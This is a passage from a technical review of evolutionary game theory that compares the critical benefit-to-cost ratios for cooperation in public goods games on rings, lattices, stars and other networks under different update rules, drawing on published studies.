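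With m = 7 and b/c = 10, a lone cooperator contributes 1 and gets nothing, and its descendants are at a disadvantage until they make up 68% of the population. A lone defector is at an even greater disadvantage, because it earns nothing while the cooperators around it earn 8.4 on average. With the same δ, the fixation probability is about 0.97% for the cooperator and about 0.93% for the defector, so cooperation is favoured but neither strategy is beneficial.

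Both types can be beneficial in a two-player game, though Gokhale and Traulsen mistakenly write that this requires more than two players. For example, if each type earns 1 against the other and 0 against itself, the weighted sums are 2 for the mutant and 1 for the resident, whichever type is the mutant.

The game in which everyone must cooperate also has a simple counterpart to the one-third law. Cooperators do better than defectors once their share x satisfies b·xᴺ⁻¹ > c, so the invasion barrier is (c/b) to the power 1/(N − 1). Cooperation is beneficial if b/c is above N(N + 1)/2, and this means that the barrier must be below

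{2/[N(N + 1)]}^(1/(N − 1)).

Kurokawa and Ihara derived the same expression when they generalised the one-third law to a repeated n-player prisoner's dilemma. It gives 1/3 for pairs and 57% for groups of seven. A strategy that needs a large majority can therefore still be beneficial in a large group, although the barrier also rises with group size.

Kurokawa and Ihara found that larger groups can make it easier for cooperation to evolve in their model under certain conditions. The threshold game shows a similar effect if the number of cooperators needed stays fixed as the group grows. When a group needs seven cooperators, the critical ratio for cooperation to be beneficial falls from 28 in a group of seven to 13 in a group of twelve, because the benefit no longer requires everyone to contribute. Beyond thirteen players it rises again. The critical ratio for cooperation to be favoured rises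 in proportion to N.

Cooperation can also be both beneficial and favoured in a game where an infinite population would never become all cooperators. With m = 4 and b/c = 8, the share of cooperators falls when it is below 24%, rises between 24% and 76%, and falls again above 76%. Renton and Page call this regime coexistence and coordination, because a mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable and so is a population of only defectors.

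Stronger selection affects the two measures differently. Gokhale and Traulsen use an exponential fitness, e^(w × payoff), which is nearly the same as 1 + δ × payoff when w is small. With this fitness, ρA/ρB is exactly e^(w × the sum of Δ(n)), so the condition for being favoured and the critical ratio of 7.45 hold at any strength of selection.

The condition for being beneficial holds only under weak selection. Wu and colleagues prove that, with exponential fitness, a mutant's fixation probability rises steadily, falls steadily, or rises to a single peak and then falls as selection strengthens. So a mutant that is less likely to take over than a neutral one under weak selection remains so under any stronger selection, but one that is more likely to take over can lose that advantage. In a population of 100 with m = 1, b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is beneficial under weak selection but not once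 w exceeds about 0.04, because stronger selection holds the population closer to the mixture and makes it harder for the last defectors to disappear.

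## One ring, three update rules

In a well-mixed population with groups of three, cooperation is favoured when b/c is above 3(Z − 1)/(Z − 3), which is 3.06 for a population of Z = 100. Groups on a ring also have three members, because each individual plays with its two neighbours. Changing the update rule on a ring does not change the groups or payoffs, so any change in the critical ratio must come from where births and deaths happen.

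### One cluster with two borders

When a single cooperator appears on a ring of defectors, the cooperators always form one unbroken block under the birth-death, death-birth and shift rules, because every offspring ends up next to its parent. Ten cooperators on a lattice could form a compact patch, a line or several fragments, but on a ring they have only one possible arrangement. The number of cooperators, n, therefore determines the probabilities T⁺(n) and T⁻(n) that n rises or falls by one. As in a well-mixed population, the ratio of a single cooperator's fixation probability to a single defector's is the product of T⁺(n)/T⁻(n) from n = 1 to N − 1, where N is the population size. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, used the unbroken block to calculate exact results for two-player games.

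A ring with at least three individuals of each type contains four kinds of player, who earn the following payoffs in the linear game.

| Player | Cooperators in its group | Payoff | With b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior cooperator | 3 | a₂ = b − c | 1 |
| Border cooperator | 2 | a₁ = 2b/3 − c | 0.33 |
| Border defector | 1 | b₁ = b/3 | 0.67 |
| Interior defector | 0 | b₀ = 0 | 0 |

The interior cooperators earn the most, but under local updating they may have little or no influence on whether the block grows.

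### Birth-death: neighbours compete with each other

Under the birth-death rule, an offspring takes a neighbour's place, so a birth inside the block of cooperators only replaces one cooperator with another. The block grows when a border cooperator reproduces and its offspring lands on the defector next to it, and it shrinks when the reverse happens. In both cases the offspring has a one-half chance of landing across the border, so

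T⁺(n)/T⁻(n) = (1 + δa₁)/(1 + δb₁).

The two players at a border each have one cooperating neighbour, so the border cooperator's advantage over the border defector is the share of its own contribution that it gets back, minus the cost, or b/3 − c. A cooperator has the same advantage in a large well-mixed population. With b = 2 and c = 1, the border cooperator earns 0.33 and the border defector 0.67, so the block of cooperators tends to shrink.

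The formula changes slightly when only one individual of either type is left. A lone cooperator earns a₀ = b/3 − c, and a lone defector earns b₂ = 2b/3. Multiplying all the ratios under weak selection, Renton and Page obtain

ρC/ρD ≈ 1 + δ[(a₀ − b₂) + (Z − 2)(a₁ − b₁)].

The structure coefficients are therefore σ₀ = 1, σ₁ = Z − 2 and σ₂ = 0. In the linear game, the sum in square brackets is (Z − 3)b/3 − (Z − 1)c, so cooperation is favoured when

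b/c > 3(Z − 1)/(Z − 3).

This is the same ratio as in a well-mixed population, for every population size. The border cooperator receives b/3 from the cooperator behind it, but it also gives b/3 to the defector it competes with. The interior cooperators' high payoffs make no difference because their offspring cannot cross the border.

### Death-birth: competitors are two places apart

Under the death-birth rule, the block of cooperators can grow only when a border defector dies, and the border cooperator then competes with an interior defector for the empty site. The block can shrink only when a border cooperator dies, and the border defector then competes with an interior cooperator.

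With b = 2 and c = 1, the border cooperator earns 0.33 against the interior defector's 0, and the interior cooperator earns 1 against the border defector's 0.67. The cooperator earns more in both contests, although the border defector earns more than the border cooperator. The competitors are two places apart, so neither belongs to the other's group and a cooperator's contribution does not benefit its competitor. Ohtsuki and Nowak describe this as competition on a larger scale than interaction.

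Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, found that on a large ring under weak selection, the block tends to grow when

a₁ + a₂ > b₀ + b₁.

Their exact structure coefficients for any population size are σ₀ = 1, σ₁ = Z − 2 and σ₂ = Z − 3. The new coefficient, σ₂, gives weight to the comparison between a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, who earns b − c, and a defector surrounded by defectors, who earns nothing. For the linear game, cooperation is favoured when

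b/c > 3(Z − 2)/(2(Z − 3)),

which is 1.52 for Z = 100 and approaches 3/2 on a large ring. At b/c = 3/2 the border cooperator and the interior defector both earn 0, and the interior cooperator and the border defector both earn c/2, so both contests are even. This also means that the value of 3/2 does not depend on weak selection. In other games it can matter: Ohtsuki and Nowak found that the death-birth condition for a general two-player game changes between weak and strong selection, while the birth-death condition stays the same on a large ring.

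Their results for cooperation look different at first. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost for each neighbour to receive a benefit, but gets nothing back from its own contribution. They found that the birth-death rule never favours cooperation, however large the benefit, while the death-birth rule favours it when the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 2 + 4/(Z − 4).

Hauert's method of splitting a linear public goods game into two-player games shows that the results agree. A cooperator on the ring gives b/3 to each neighbour at a net cost of (c − b/3)/2 per neighbour, so the benefit-to-cost ratio of the two-player game is 2b/(3c − b). This ratio becomes infinite at b/c = 3, the critical ratio for birth-death on a large ring. Setting it equal to 2 + 4/(Z − 4), the two-player critical ratio for death-birth, gives b/c = 3(Z − 2)/(2(Z − 3)), the critical ratio for death-birth in the public goods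 game.

Ohtsuki and Nowak also studied an imitation rule, under which a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Under this rule, the threshold in their game is 4 on a large ring, which corresponds to b/c = 2 in the linear public goods game. Cooperation needs a larger benefit than under death-birth because the individual at the border also competes to keep its own strategy.

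### The shift rule: everyone competes with everyone

Under the shift rule, everyone between the birth and the death moves one place, so the block of cooperators grows whenever a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, even if both are far from a border. It shrinks whenever a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies.

The ratio T⁺(n)/T⁻(n) is therefore the average fitness of the cooperators divided by that of the defectors, as in a well-mixed population, but cooperators on a ring mostly share their groups with other cooperators.

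The average payoffs follow from what crosses the borders. If a cooperator has two cooperating neighbours, it receives the full benefit b. At each border, a cooperator misses one contribution of b/3 and a defector gains one. Across the whole ring, cooperators therefore miss 2b/3 in total and defectors gain 2b/3, whatever the size of the block. With n cooperators,

- the average cooperator earns b − c − 2b/(3n)
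- the average defector earns 2b/(3(Z − n))

A lone cooperator misses both contributions and earns b/3 − c, so the formula also holds for n = 1. As the block grows, more cooperators share the loss, so the loss per cooperator shrinks. *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion* (Pavlogiannis, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar explanation for the two-player game: the defectors' total payoff stays constant as the population grows, while every additional interior cooperator earns b − c.

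Cooperation is favoured if the cooperators' average advantage is positive when every stage of the invasion counts equally. The terms 1/n and 1/(Z − n) each add up to H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(Z − 1) over the whole invasion, so the condition is

(Z − 1)(b − c) − 4bH/3 > 0,

or

b/c > 3(Z − 1)/(3(Z − 1) − 4H).

For Z = 100, H is 5.18 and the critical ratio is 1.07. H grows only as the logarithm of Z, so on a large ring the borders have a negligible effect and the critical ratio approaches 1. No rule could do much better in this game, because a population of cooperators earns less than a population of defectors when b is below c.

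Early in the invasion, cooperators can be at a disadvantage. With b = 1.2 and c = 1 on a ring of 100, they earn less on average than defectors until there are five cooperators. With b = 2, they earn less only when there is a single cooperator or a single defector. Cooperation can therefore be favoured, and beneficial, even though a lone cooperator is less likely to reproduce than a defector.

### What the update rule changes

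The table compares the linear game on a ring with the same game in a well-mixed population. For this game, the critical ratios for cooperation to be favoured and to be beneficial are equal under all these rules.

| Population and rule | σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ | Critical b/c | Z = 20 | Z = 100 | Z = 1,000 | Large Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, groups of three | 1, 1, (Z − 3)/Z | 3(Z − 1)/(Z − 3) | 3.35 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 3 |
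| Ring, birth-death | 1, Z − 2, 0 | 3(Z − 1)/(Z − 3) | 3.35 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 3 |
| Ring, death-birth | 1, Z − 2, Z − 3 | 3(Z − 2)/(2(Z − 3)) | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 3/2 |
| Ring, shift | 1, 2H − 2, Z − 2H | 3(Z − 1)/(3(Z − 1) − 4H) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1 |

In the linear game, the ring structure alone does not help cooperators under the birth-death rule, but it halves the benefit they need under death-birth. When the ring is combined with global updating, the benefit of cooperation needs to be only slightly greater than its cost. On rings of ten individuals or fewer, however, the critical ratio is slightly lower for death-birth than for the shift rule, because a large share of the cooperators are always at a border.

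The effect on a single invasion is small when selection is weak. With b = 2, c = 1, δ = 0.001 and Z = 100, a lone cooperator has a 0.983% chance of taking over under birth-death, 1.016% under death-birth and 1.043% under the shift rule, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. In a well-mixed population with groups of three, the chance is also 0.983%.

Cooperators always form a single block under all three rules, so they are equally clustered. The rules differ in whose payoffs affect the size of the block. Following Peña and colleagues, we can measure this by dividing the structure coefficients by their sum and treating the results as probabilities. Let J be the average number of co-players of a player's own type under these probabilities. In the linear game with groups of three, the critical ratio is then 3/(2J − 1). For Z = 100, J is 0.99 under birth-death and in a well-mixed population,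 1.49 under death-birth, and 1.90 under the shift rule. Birth-death gives almost all the weight to border players, who have one neighbour of each type, while the shift rule gives about 90% of it to interior players.

Group size and clustering alone therefore do not determine the critical ratio. Ohtsuki and Nowak separated the scales of interaction and replacement differently, letting individuals play with the whole population while offspring still replaced neighbours on the ring. Under weak selection, the birth-death, death-birth and imitation rules all gave the same conditions as a well-mixed population, including the one-third law. A cluster helps cooperators only if they play with their neighbours and compete with individuals further away.

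*The cancellation effect at the group level* (2020) finds a related difference in a population divided into groups. The birth-death condition contains a term for competition between related groups, which makes cooperation harder, but the shift condition does not.

### The shape of the benefit

In a well-mixed population, the critical ratio for cooperation to be favoured does not depend on the shape of the benefit function. On a ring it does, but for groups of three the only thing that matters about the shape is D = β(2/3) − β(1/3), the increase in the benefit when a group goes from one cooperator to two. In the linear game, D is 1/3. Cooperation is favoured when b/c is above

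- (Z − 1)/((Z − 3)D) under birth-death
- 2(Z − 2)/((Z − 3)(1 + D)) under death-birth
- (Z − 1)/(Z − 2H + (2H − 3)D) under the shift rule

The next table gives the critical ratios for Z = 100. The S-shaped benefits have a steepness of s = 10.

| Benefit function | Well-mixed | Birth-death | Death-birth | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.06 | 3.06 | 1.52 | 1.07 |
| S-shaped, steepest at 0.2 or 0.8 | 3.06 | 4.51 | 1.65 | 1.08 |
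| S-shaped, steepest at 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Threshold, one or all three must cooperate | 3.06 | never | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| Threshold, two must cooperate | 3.06 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The birth-death rule is the most sensitive to the shape because it compares only the two border players. If a group needs two cooperators, the border cooperator's group has two and receives the benefit, while the border defector's group has one and does not. The block therefore grows once b is slightly larger than c. If one cooperator is enough, both border players receive the benefit, and if all three must cooperate, neither does. In both cases the border cooperator is worse off by exactly c, so no benefit is large enough to make cooperation favoured or beneficial.

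Under the birth-death rule, a ring can thus be much better or much worse for cooperation than a well-mixed population. Under the death-birth rule, however, Peña and colleagues proved that cooperation is favoured on a ring whenever it is favoured in a well-mixed population of the same size, for any game in which having more cooperating co-players never lowers a player's payoff. They also simulated the game in which one cooperator is enough, using networks of 100 individuals and 10 million runs for each fixation probability. The results for the ring agreed well with the formula.

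*Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games* makes the same kind of comparison for well-mixed populations and finds that larger ones are better for cooperation because cooperators compete less with each other locally.

Under the shift rule, the shape of the benefit function has a small effect at Z = 100 and none in the large-ring limit, where the critical ratio is always 1. In a finite population, the shape still affects whether the two measures of success agree. For Z = 100, cooperation becomes beneficial at b/c = 1.04 if one cooperator is enough and at 1.18 if all three must cooperate, but it becomes favoured at 1.10 in both cases.

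On a large ring this difference disappears under all three rules. The payoff comparisons that decide whether the block grows are almost the same at every stage of the invasion, so giving extra weight to the early stages has no effect. In a large well-mixed population, by contrast, cooperation becomes beneficial at ratios of 2 and 6 in these two threshold games.

### Maximising the payoff of the population

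Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak introduced the shift rule on a ring in *Evolutionary shift dynamics on a cycle* (2012). They showed that, in the limit of a large population, the dynamics act to maximise the payoff of the whole population. With two strategies, this happens because the structure coefficient σ₂ becomes far larger than σ₀ and σ₁ as Z grows, and A is therefore favoured over B when a₂ > b₀. Everyone earns a₂ in a population of A-players and b₀ in a population of B-players, so the favoured strategy is the one that gives the higher payoff when everybody uses it.

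The same holds for two-player games. Let R, S, T and P again be the payoffs for mutual cooperation, cooperating with a defector, defecting against a cooperator and mutual defection. On a large ring under weak selection, cooperation is favoured when

- R + S > T + P under birth-death
- 3R + S > T + 3P under death-birth
- R > P under the shift rule

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the birth-death condition fails, since 3 is less than 6. The death-birth condition holds narrowly, 9 against 8. Raising T to 7 would make it fail but would not affect the shift condition. Under the shift rule, the temptation to defect, T, matters less as the ring grows, because only the two defectors at the borders can exploit a cooperator.

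This maximum is taken only over populations in which everyone uses the same strategy. In a threshold game where one cooperator is enough, a ring with a cooperator in every third place would give everyone the benefit and earn b − c/3 per player. The shift dynamics instead favour a population of all cooperators, which earns only b − c per player. A single mutant's descendants could not form the more efficient pattern, because they always stay next to one another on the ring.

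The shift rule loses much of its advantage on a two-dimensional grid, where moving a line of individuals to make room for a newborn can break up clusters of cooperators. The rule also assumes that a division on one side of the ring can accompany a death on the other. Renton relaxes this assumption in a model of a ring of cells that divide only when they have room.

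## Lattices and other fixed networks with local updating

On a large ring, where cooperators always form a single block, the death-birth rule halves the benefit they need in the linear game. On a lattice they can form many shapes, so researchers have to average over arrangements. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* explains that weak selection makes this manageable, because clusters then form by neutral drift, with offspring landing next to their parents, and the game does not affect the pattern of clusters.

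### The rule for pairs

The simplest network model uses the two-player donation game, as in Ohtsuki and Nowak's ring study. In this game, a cooperator gets nothing back from its own contribution. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki, Christoph Hauert, Erez Lieberman and Martin Nowak studied large networks on which everyone has k neighbours. They found that, under the death-birth rule and weak selection, cooperation is both favoured and beneficial if the ratio of benefit to cost is above k. The threshold is therefore 4 on a square lattice and 6 on a hexagonal one.

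The derivation uses pair approximation, which assumes that the type of a player's neighbour depends on the player's own type but not on the types of the player's other neighbours. This assumption is exact only on an infinite tree, a network without loops. It implies that, after a short time, the probability that a neighbour is a cooperator is higher by 1/(k − 1) for a cooperator than for a defector.

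Suppose an individual dies, and a cooperator and a defector next to the empty site compete to fill it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, so the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It receives one extra benefit and pays k costs, so the benefit must be more than k times the cost for cooperation to be favoured.

Under the birth-death rule, the competitors are neighbours. As on the ring, the benefit that the cooperator gives its competitor cancels the benefit it gains from its extra cooperating neighbour. Only its k costs remain, so cooperation fails however large the benefit is.

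Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, were troubled that the order of births and deaths in a model could matter so much, since real populations follow no strict order. They studied a mixed rule that uses death-birth in a share d of the steps and birth-death in the rest, under which cooperation succeeds if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above k/d. They conclude that pure birth-death is a special case, because any share of death-birth steps makes the required ratio finite. That ratio can still be very large, since on a square lattice it is 8 if half the steps are death-birth and 40 if a tenth are.

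The rule for pairs doesn't rely on pair approximation. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, give exact results for any network on which everyone has k neighbours, with or without loops. For a single cooperator, the critical ratio is k(Z − 2)/(Z − 2k) wherever the cooperator appears, and it approaches k as the population grows. In a population of 100, it is 4.26 for k = 4 and 6.68 for k = 6.

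Chen and colleagues also calculated the critical ratio for any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors. Placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the ratio, for example from 5.41 to 5.24 on a square lattice of 25 individuals. On large networks, the critical ratio is close to k for every starting arrangement. Under birth-death updating, cooperation does not succeed from any starting arrangement.

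### From pairs to groups

The conversion between the two games on the ring works for groups of any size. Suppose each player has one group, made up of itself and its N − 1 = k neighbours. A cooperator gives b/N to each neighbour and, after the share that returns to it, pays a net cost of (c − b/N)/(N − 1) per neighbour. The linear public goods game is therefore a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of

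b(N − 1)/(Nc − b).

If the donation game on the same network has a critical ratio t, this expression must be greater than t. Solving for b/c gives

b/c > tN/(N − 1 + t).

Under death-birth updating on a large network, t = k = N − 1, and the critical ratio is N/2, or (k + 1)/2. This ratio is 2.5 on a square lattice and 3.5 on a hexagonal one.

Under birth-death, t is infinite on a large network, and the critical ratio is N. At that ratio, contributors get back exactly what they put in from their own contribution, so the network doesn't help cooperators. For the mixed rule, t = k/d and the formula gives (k + 1)/(1 + d). On a hexagonal lattice, the critical ratio is then 7 with only birth-death steps, 4.67 with an equal mix and 3.5 with only death-birth steps. In the donation game, cooperation can succeed under death-birth but fails under birth-death. Here the critical ratios differ only by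 a factor of two, because contributors receive a share of their own contribution.

In a finite population, the death-birth ratio is N(Z − 2)/(2(Z − N)), which is exact for the ring (N = 3). The birth-death ratio is N(Z − 1)/(Z − N), the same as in a well-mixed population. For a hexagonal lattice of 100 individuals, the two ratios are 3.69 and 7.45. Under weak selection, the effect on a single invasion is small. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.001 under death-birth, a lone cooperator on this lattice has a 1.017% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.

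Peña and colleagues derive the ratio (k + 1)/2 from the structure coefficients. With J defined as on the ring, the critical ratio for the linear game is (k + 1)/(2J + 1 − k). J is k/2 in a large well-mixed population and (k + 1)/2 on a large network under death-birth updating. This average difference of half a co-player halves the critical ratio because, in a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors receive almost exactly the same benefits from others.

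### Benefits that are not linear

The linear game depends only on the average J, but in other games the whole set of structure coefficients matters. For a large network where everyone has three neighbours, Peña and colleagues use pair approximation to estimate the coefficients as 7/144, 31/144, 61/144 and 45/144. In a threshold game with groups of four, cooperation is then favoured when b/c is above

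- 3.2 if one cooperator is enough
- 1.45 if two or three must cooperate
- 3.2 if all four must cooperate

The linear game has a critical ratio of 2, and in a large well-mixed population the critical ratio is 4 for all of these games. As on the ring, the network helps cooperators most when producing the benefit takes an intermediate number of them.

These estimates are less reliable for lattices. Peña and colleagues simulated the volunteer's dilemma, in which one cooperator is enough to produce the public good, and found the estimates fairly accurate on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. On square and hexagonal lattices, the actual critical ratio was higher than the estimate. With six or more neighbours, it was also higher than in a well-mixed population.

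The error arises because pair approximation ignores loops. On a hexagonal lattice, two neighbours of the same cell are often neighbours of each other. In the volunteer's dilemma, the benefit side of the condition depends only on the last structure coefficient, which concerns players surrounded by their own type. Pair approximation overestimates this coefficient on a lattice. For k = 6 in a large population, it gives a critical ratio of 6.72, compared with 7 for a well-mixed population, so a small error can reverse the ranking.

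Loops don't affect the linear game in this way. Its exact critical ratio depends only on k and Z, so J is the same on a lattice as on a random network with the same k and Z. Loops can change only the spread of the weights around this average. Peña and colleagues did not simulate the linear game, so the errors they found should not be taken as evidence against its ratio of (k + 1)/2. Those errors do matter for cells, because the benefits of growth factors are probably S-shaped.

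### How far the good spreads

A diffusing molecule does not stop at a producer's immediate neighbours. Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, model this directly. Each cooperator makes a good with a total benefit b at a cost c. A unit of the good moves at random from cell to cell until some cell uses it, and λ is the average number of steps it takes. Let φ₀ be the share that the producer uses itself and φ₁ the average share that each of its neighbours uses. Under death-birth and weak selection, cooperation is favoured when

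b/c > 1/(φ₀ + φ₁).

Only one neighbour's share appears in the rule, for the same reason as in the donation game. A cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its competitor, so its advantage is its own share plus one neighbour's share. The rule holds for any way of sharing the good, as long as the network and the sharing look the same from every cell. In the linear game with one group per player, each member receives 1/(k + 1) of the good, and the rule gives (k + 1)/2 again.

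Allen and colleagues estimate that λ is about 3 for the sugars that yeast cells release with the enzyme invertase. With λ = 3, their formulas give a critical ratio of 4 in a well-mixed population, 2.85 on a flat hexagonal sheet, 2.66 on a square lattice and 1.82 in a single line of cells. Cooperation becomes harder as the good spreads further, as cells have more neighbours, and as the colony grows in more dimensions.

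If some of the good decays before a cell can use it, part of the benefit is lost, but the rest stays closer to the producer. Allen and colleagues show that this loss always outweighs the gain from keeping the good closer. If the good decays as fast as cells use it, the critical ratio on the hexagonal sheet rises from 2.85 to about 4.04.

They use the model to explain why two experiments on bacteria gave different results. In a thicker medium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells that make siderophores, molecules that collect iron, did better, but *Escherichia coli* cells that make colicins, which kill competitors, did not. The thicker medium kept the cells in place in both experiments, but it slowed the siderophores much more than the colicins.

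### Joining the neighbours' groups

When players also join their neighbours' groups, as in many lattice models, a cooperator contributes to k + 1 groups, and part of its contribution reaches the neighbours of its neighbours. The rule for diffusing goods gives the effect on the critical ratio.

Suppose payoffs are averages over all the groups a player belongs to. The cooperator still gets back 1/(k + 1) of what it produces. A neighbour receives something from every group that contains both of them, which includes the groups centred on the cooperator, on the neighbour and on anyone who is a neighbour of both. If two neighbours have s common neighbours on average, φ₁ is (2 + s)/(k + 1)², and the critical ratio on a large lattice is

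(k + 1)²/(k + 3 + s).

The number of triangles that contain a given pair of neighbours is s. With more triangles, more of the good stays among a cooperator's neighbours, which lowers the critical ratio. The table compares this model with the one-group model for the linear game under death-birth updating in a large population.

| Network | k | s | Random groups | One group per player | All neighbours' groups |
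|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Square | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Kagome | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.13 |
| Hexagonal | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.45 |
| Square with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.79 |

On the honeycomb lattice, individuals sit at the corners of hexagons and each has three neighbours. The kagome lattice is a pattern of triangles that meet only at their corners. Each individual has four neighbours (k = 4) on both the kagome and square lattices, so comparing the two isolates the effect of triangles.

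Wang and Su report the same value as the last one in the table for a square lattice with groups of nine. A tree with eight neighbours per player would need 7.36, so triangles account for a large part of the benefit of this lattice. In the one-group model, triangles make no difference because two effects cancel. A triangle lets a cooperator's contribution reach one of its competitors, but it also makes the competitor's other neighbours less likely to be of the cooperator's type.

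Under birth-death, the critical ratio in a large population is N in both models, with or without triangles. Wang and Su obtain similar results for small-world networks, which they build by randomly redirecting some of the links in a ring where everyone has four neighbours. Redirecting links destroys triangles and raises the critical ratio, but the effect is large only under death-birth. They explain that players interact with second neighbours in joined groups and compete with second neighbours under death-birth, so triangles can affect both interaction and competition.

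Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, warn that the usual way of building groups from a network contains hidden assumptions, including a large overlap between groups, and that these can strongly affect the results. For the linear game on a square lattice, adding the neighbours' groups raises the critical ratio from 2.5 to 3.57.

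### Unequal numbers of neighbours

Wang and Su's theory covers any network, including the many real ones in which a few individuals have many neighbours and many have few. It uses the average time since two individuals last shared an ancestor, which indicates how likely they are to be of the same type. Linear equations give these times for all pairs, and the critical ratio is calculated from the times and the groups. In their model, every player joins all its neighbours' groups and earns the average payoff.

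The extreme case of inequality is the star, in which one hub is connected to all the other individuals, the leaves. In the donation game, cooperation can't succeed on a star. In the public goods game, Wang and Su find a critical ratio of 4, however many leaves there are. Under death-birth, the reason is simple:

- When a leaf dies, the hub's offspring always replaces it. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, so only the leaves' payoffs matter.
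- Each leaf belongs to the hub's group and to its own group of two. A cooperating leaf pays c in each.
- Its contribution to the hub's group benefits all the leaves equally, so it gives no leaf an advantage. Its contribution to its own group returns b/2.

A cooperating leaf therefore does better than a defecting one if b/2 > 2c, so the critical ratio b/c is 4. If each player earned a payoff only from its own group, the same argument would give a critical ratio of 2. Connecting the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical ratio from 4 to 1.82 under death-birth updating.

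The star does well because most of its members have tiny groups in which a contributor gets back half of what it produces. Unequal numbers of links alone don't guarantee a low critical ratio. Wang and Su generated random networks of 100 individuals in which new members prefer to attach to well-connected ones. As this preference increased, the critical ratio fell slightly and then rose. On another kind of random network, adding links raised the ratio, as on lattices.

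Wang and Su also analysed all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight individuals. Around 99% had a critical ratio of at most 30, and only the network in which everyone is connected to everyone else ruled out cooperation. In the donation game under death-birth updating, more than half of the networks ruled it out. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because no group in these networks has more than eight members, so at a ratio of 30 a contribution returns several times its cost to the contributor.

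Their four networks from real data were less helpful to cooperators than regular networks with the same average number of neighbours. For 16 allied and opposed tribes in New Guinea, the critical ratio was between about 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs were averages or totals. These high ratios are probably due largely to the small population, since random groups of the same average size in a population of 16 would need a ratio of about 16.

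### Groups of other kinds

Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024), in *When selection pays*, let each player form groups of N by choosing N − 1 of its k neighbours, instead of including them all. Their critical ratio under death-birth updating is kN/(k + N − 1), which is the conversion formula with t = k. With eight neighbours and groups of five it is 3.33, compared with 4.5 when groups include all eight. They checked their results numerically by solving the equation derived from pair approximation, which does not test the approximation itself.

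Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, describe the population by its groups instead of its links. Each individual belongs to G groups of N members and competes with everyone who shares a group with it. Cooperators pay a cost in each group. For large populations under death-birth updating, pair approximation gives a critical ratio of GN/(G + 1). An individual with six neighbours could belong to three groups of three, which gives 2.25, or to two groups of four, which gives 2.67. A single group of seven centred on each individual would need 3.5. As G increases, the ratio approaches N from below, so group size matters more than the number of neighbours.

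Guo and colleagues also derived the conversion formula for their networks, where t is the critical ratio of the donation game between members of the same groups. Overlap between groups lowers t because an individual competes more often with the few others who share several groups with it. For 100 individuals who each belong to four groups of four, the formula gives a critical ratio of 3.35 if no two individuals share more than one group, and 2.61 if the individuals stand in a ring and each group is four in a row. In large populations, pair approximation therefore gives the highest critical ratio for a given G and N, which makes it a safe estimate for the linear game.

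In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each player invests an amount between 0 and 1 and joins all its neighbours' groups. Investments change through small mutations, and the analysis finds the direction in which they evolve in an infinite population. In the linear game, investment rises to the maximum if b/c is above N²/(N + 2) and falls to zero otherwise. Since N = k + 1, this threshold equals (k + 1)²/(k + 3), the ratio for joined groups without triangles, so allowing small contributions doesn't change it.

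With other benefit functions, intermediate investments become possible. If the benefit levels off as the total investment grows, evolution can settle at a stable intermediate level. In one example with groups of five and b/c = 10, everyone ends up investing about 53% of the maximum. If the benefit is S-shaped, the outcome depends on the amount at which it rises most steeply:

- If this amount is small, there is one stable intermediate investment.
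- If it is in the middle of the range, a stable investment can exist together with a tipping point, below which investment falls to zero.
- If it is large, only a tipping point remains, and investment ends up at zero or at the maximum depending on where it starts.

These results do not measure whether a single cooperator takes over, so they do not correspond exactly to cooperation being favoured or beneficial. They do suggest that a single critical ratio poorly describes a public good with an S-shaped benefit when cells can adjust how much they produce.

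### Simulations with stronger selection

A large literature in statistical physics uses simulations to study public goods games on lattices. The simulations typically begin with cooperators and defectors scattered at random, and researchers measure the share of cooperators after a long time. Selection is strong enough for payoffs to shape the clusters that form.

Flores, Amaral and Vainstein (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, compared seven lattices under the same conditions. At each step, a random player compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and copies the neighbour with a probability that rises with the payoff difference. A noise parameter sets how often players copy a less successful neighbour. Cooperation needed a higher b/c on lattices where players had more neighbours, as in the theory. At the same ratio of b/c to group size, however, cooperators on two-dimensional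 lattices did better the more neighbours they had.

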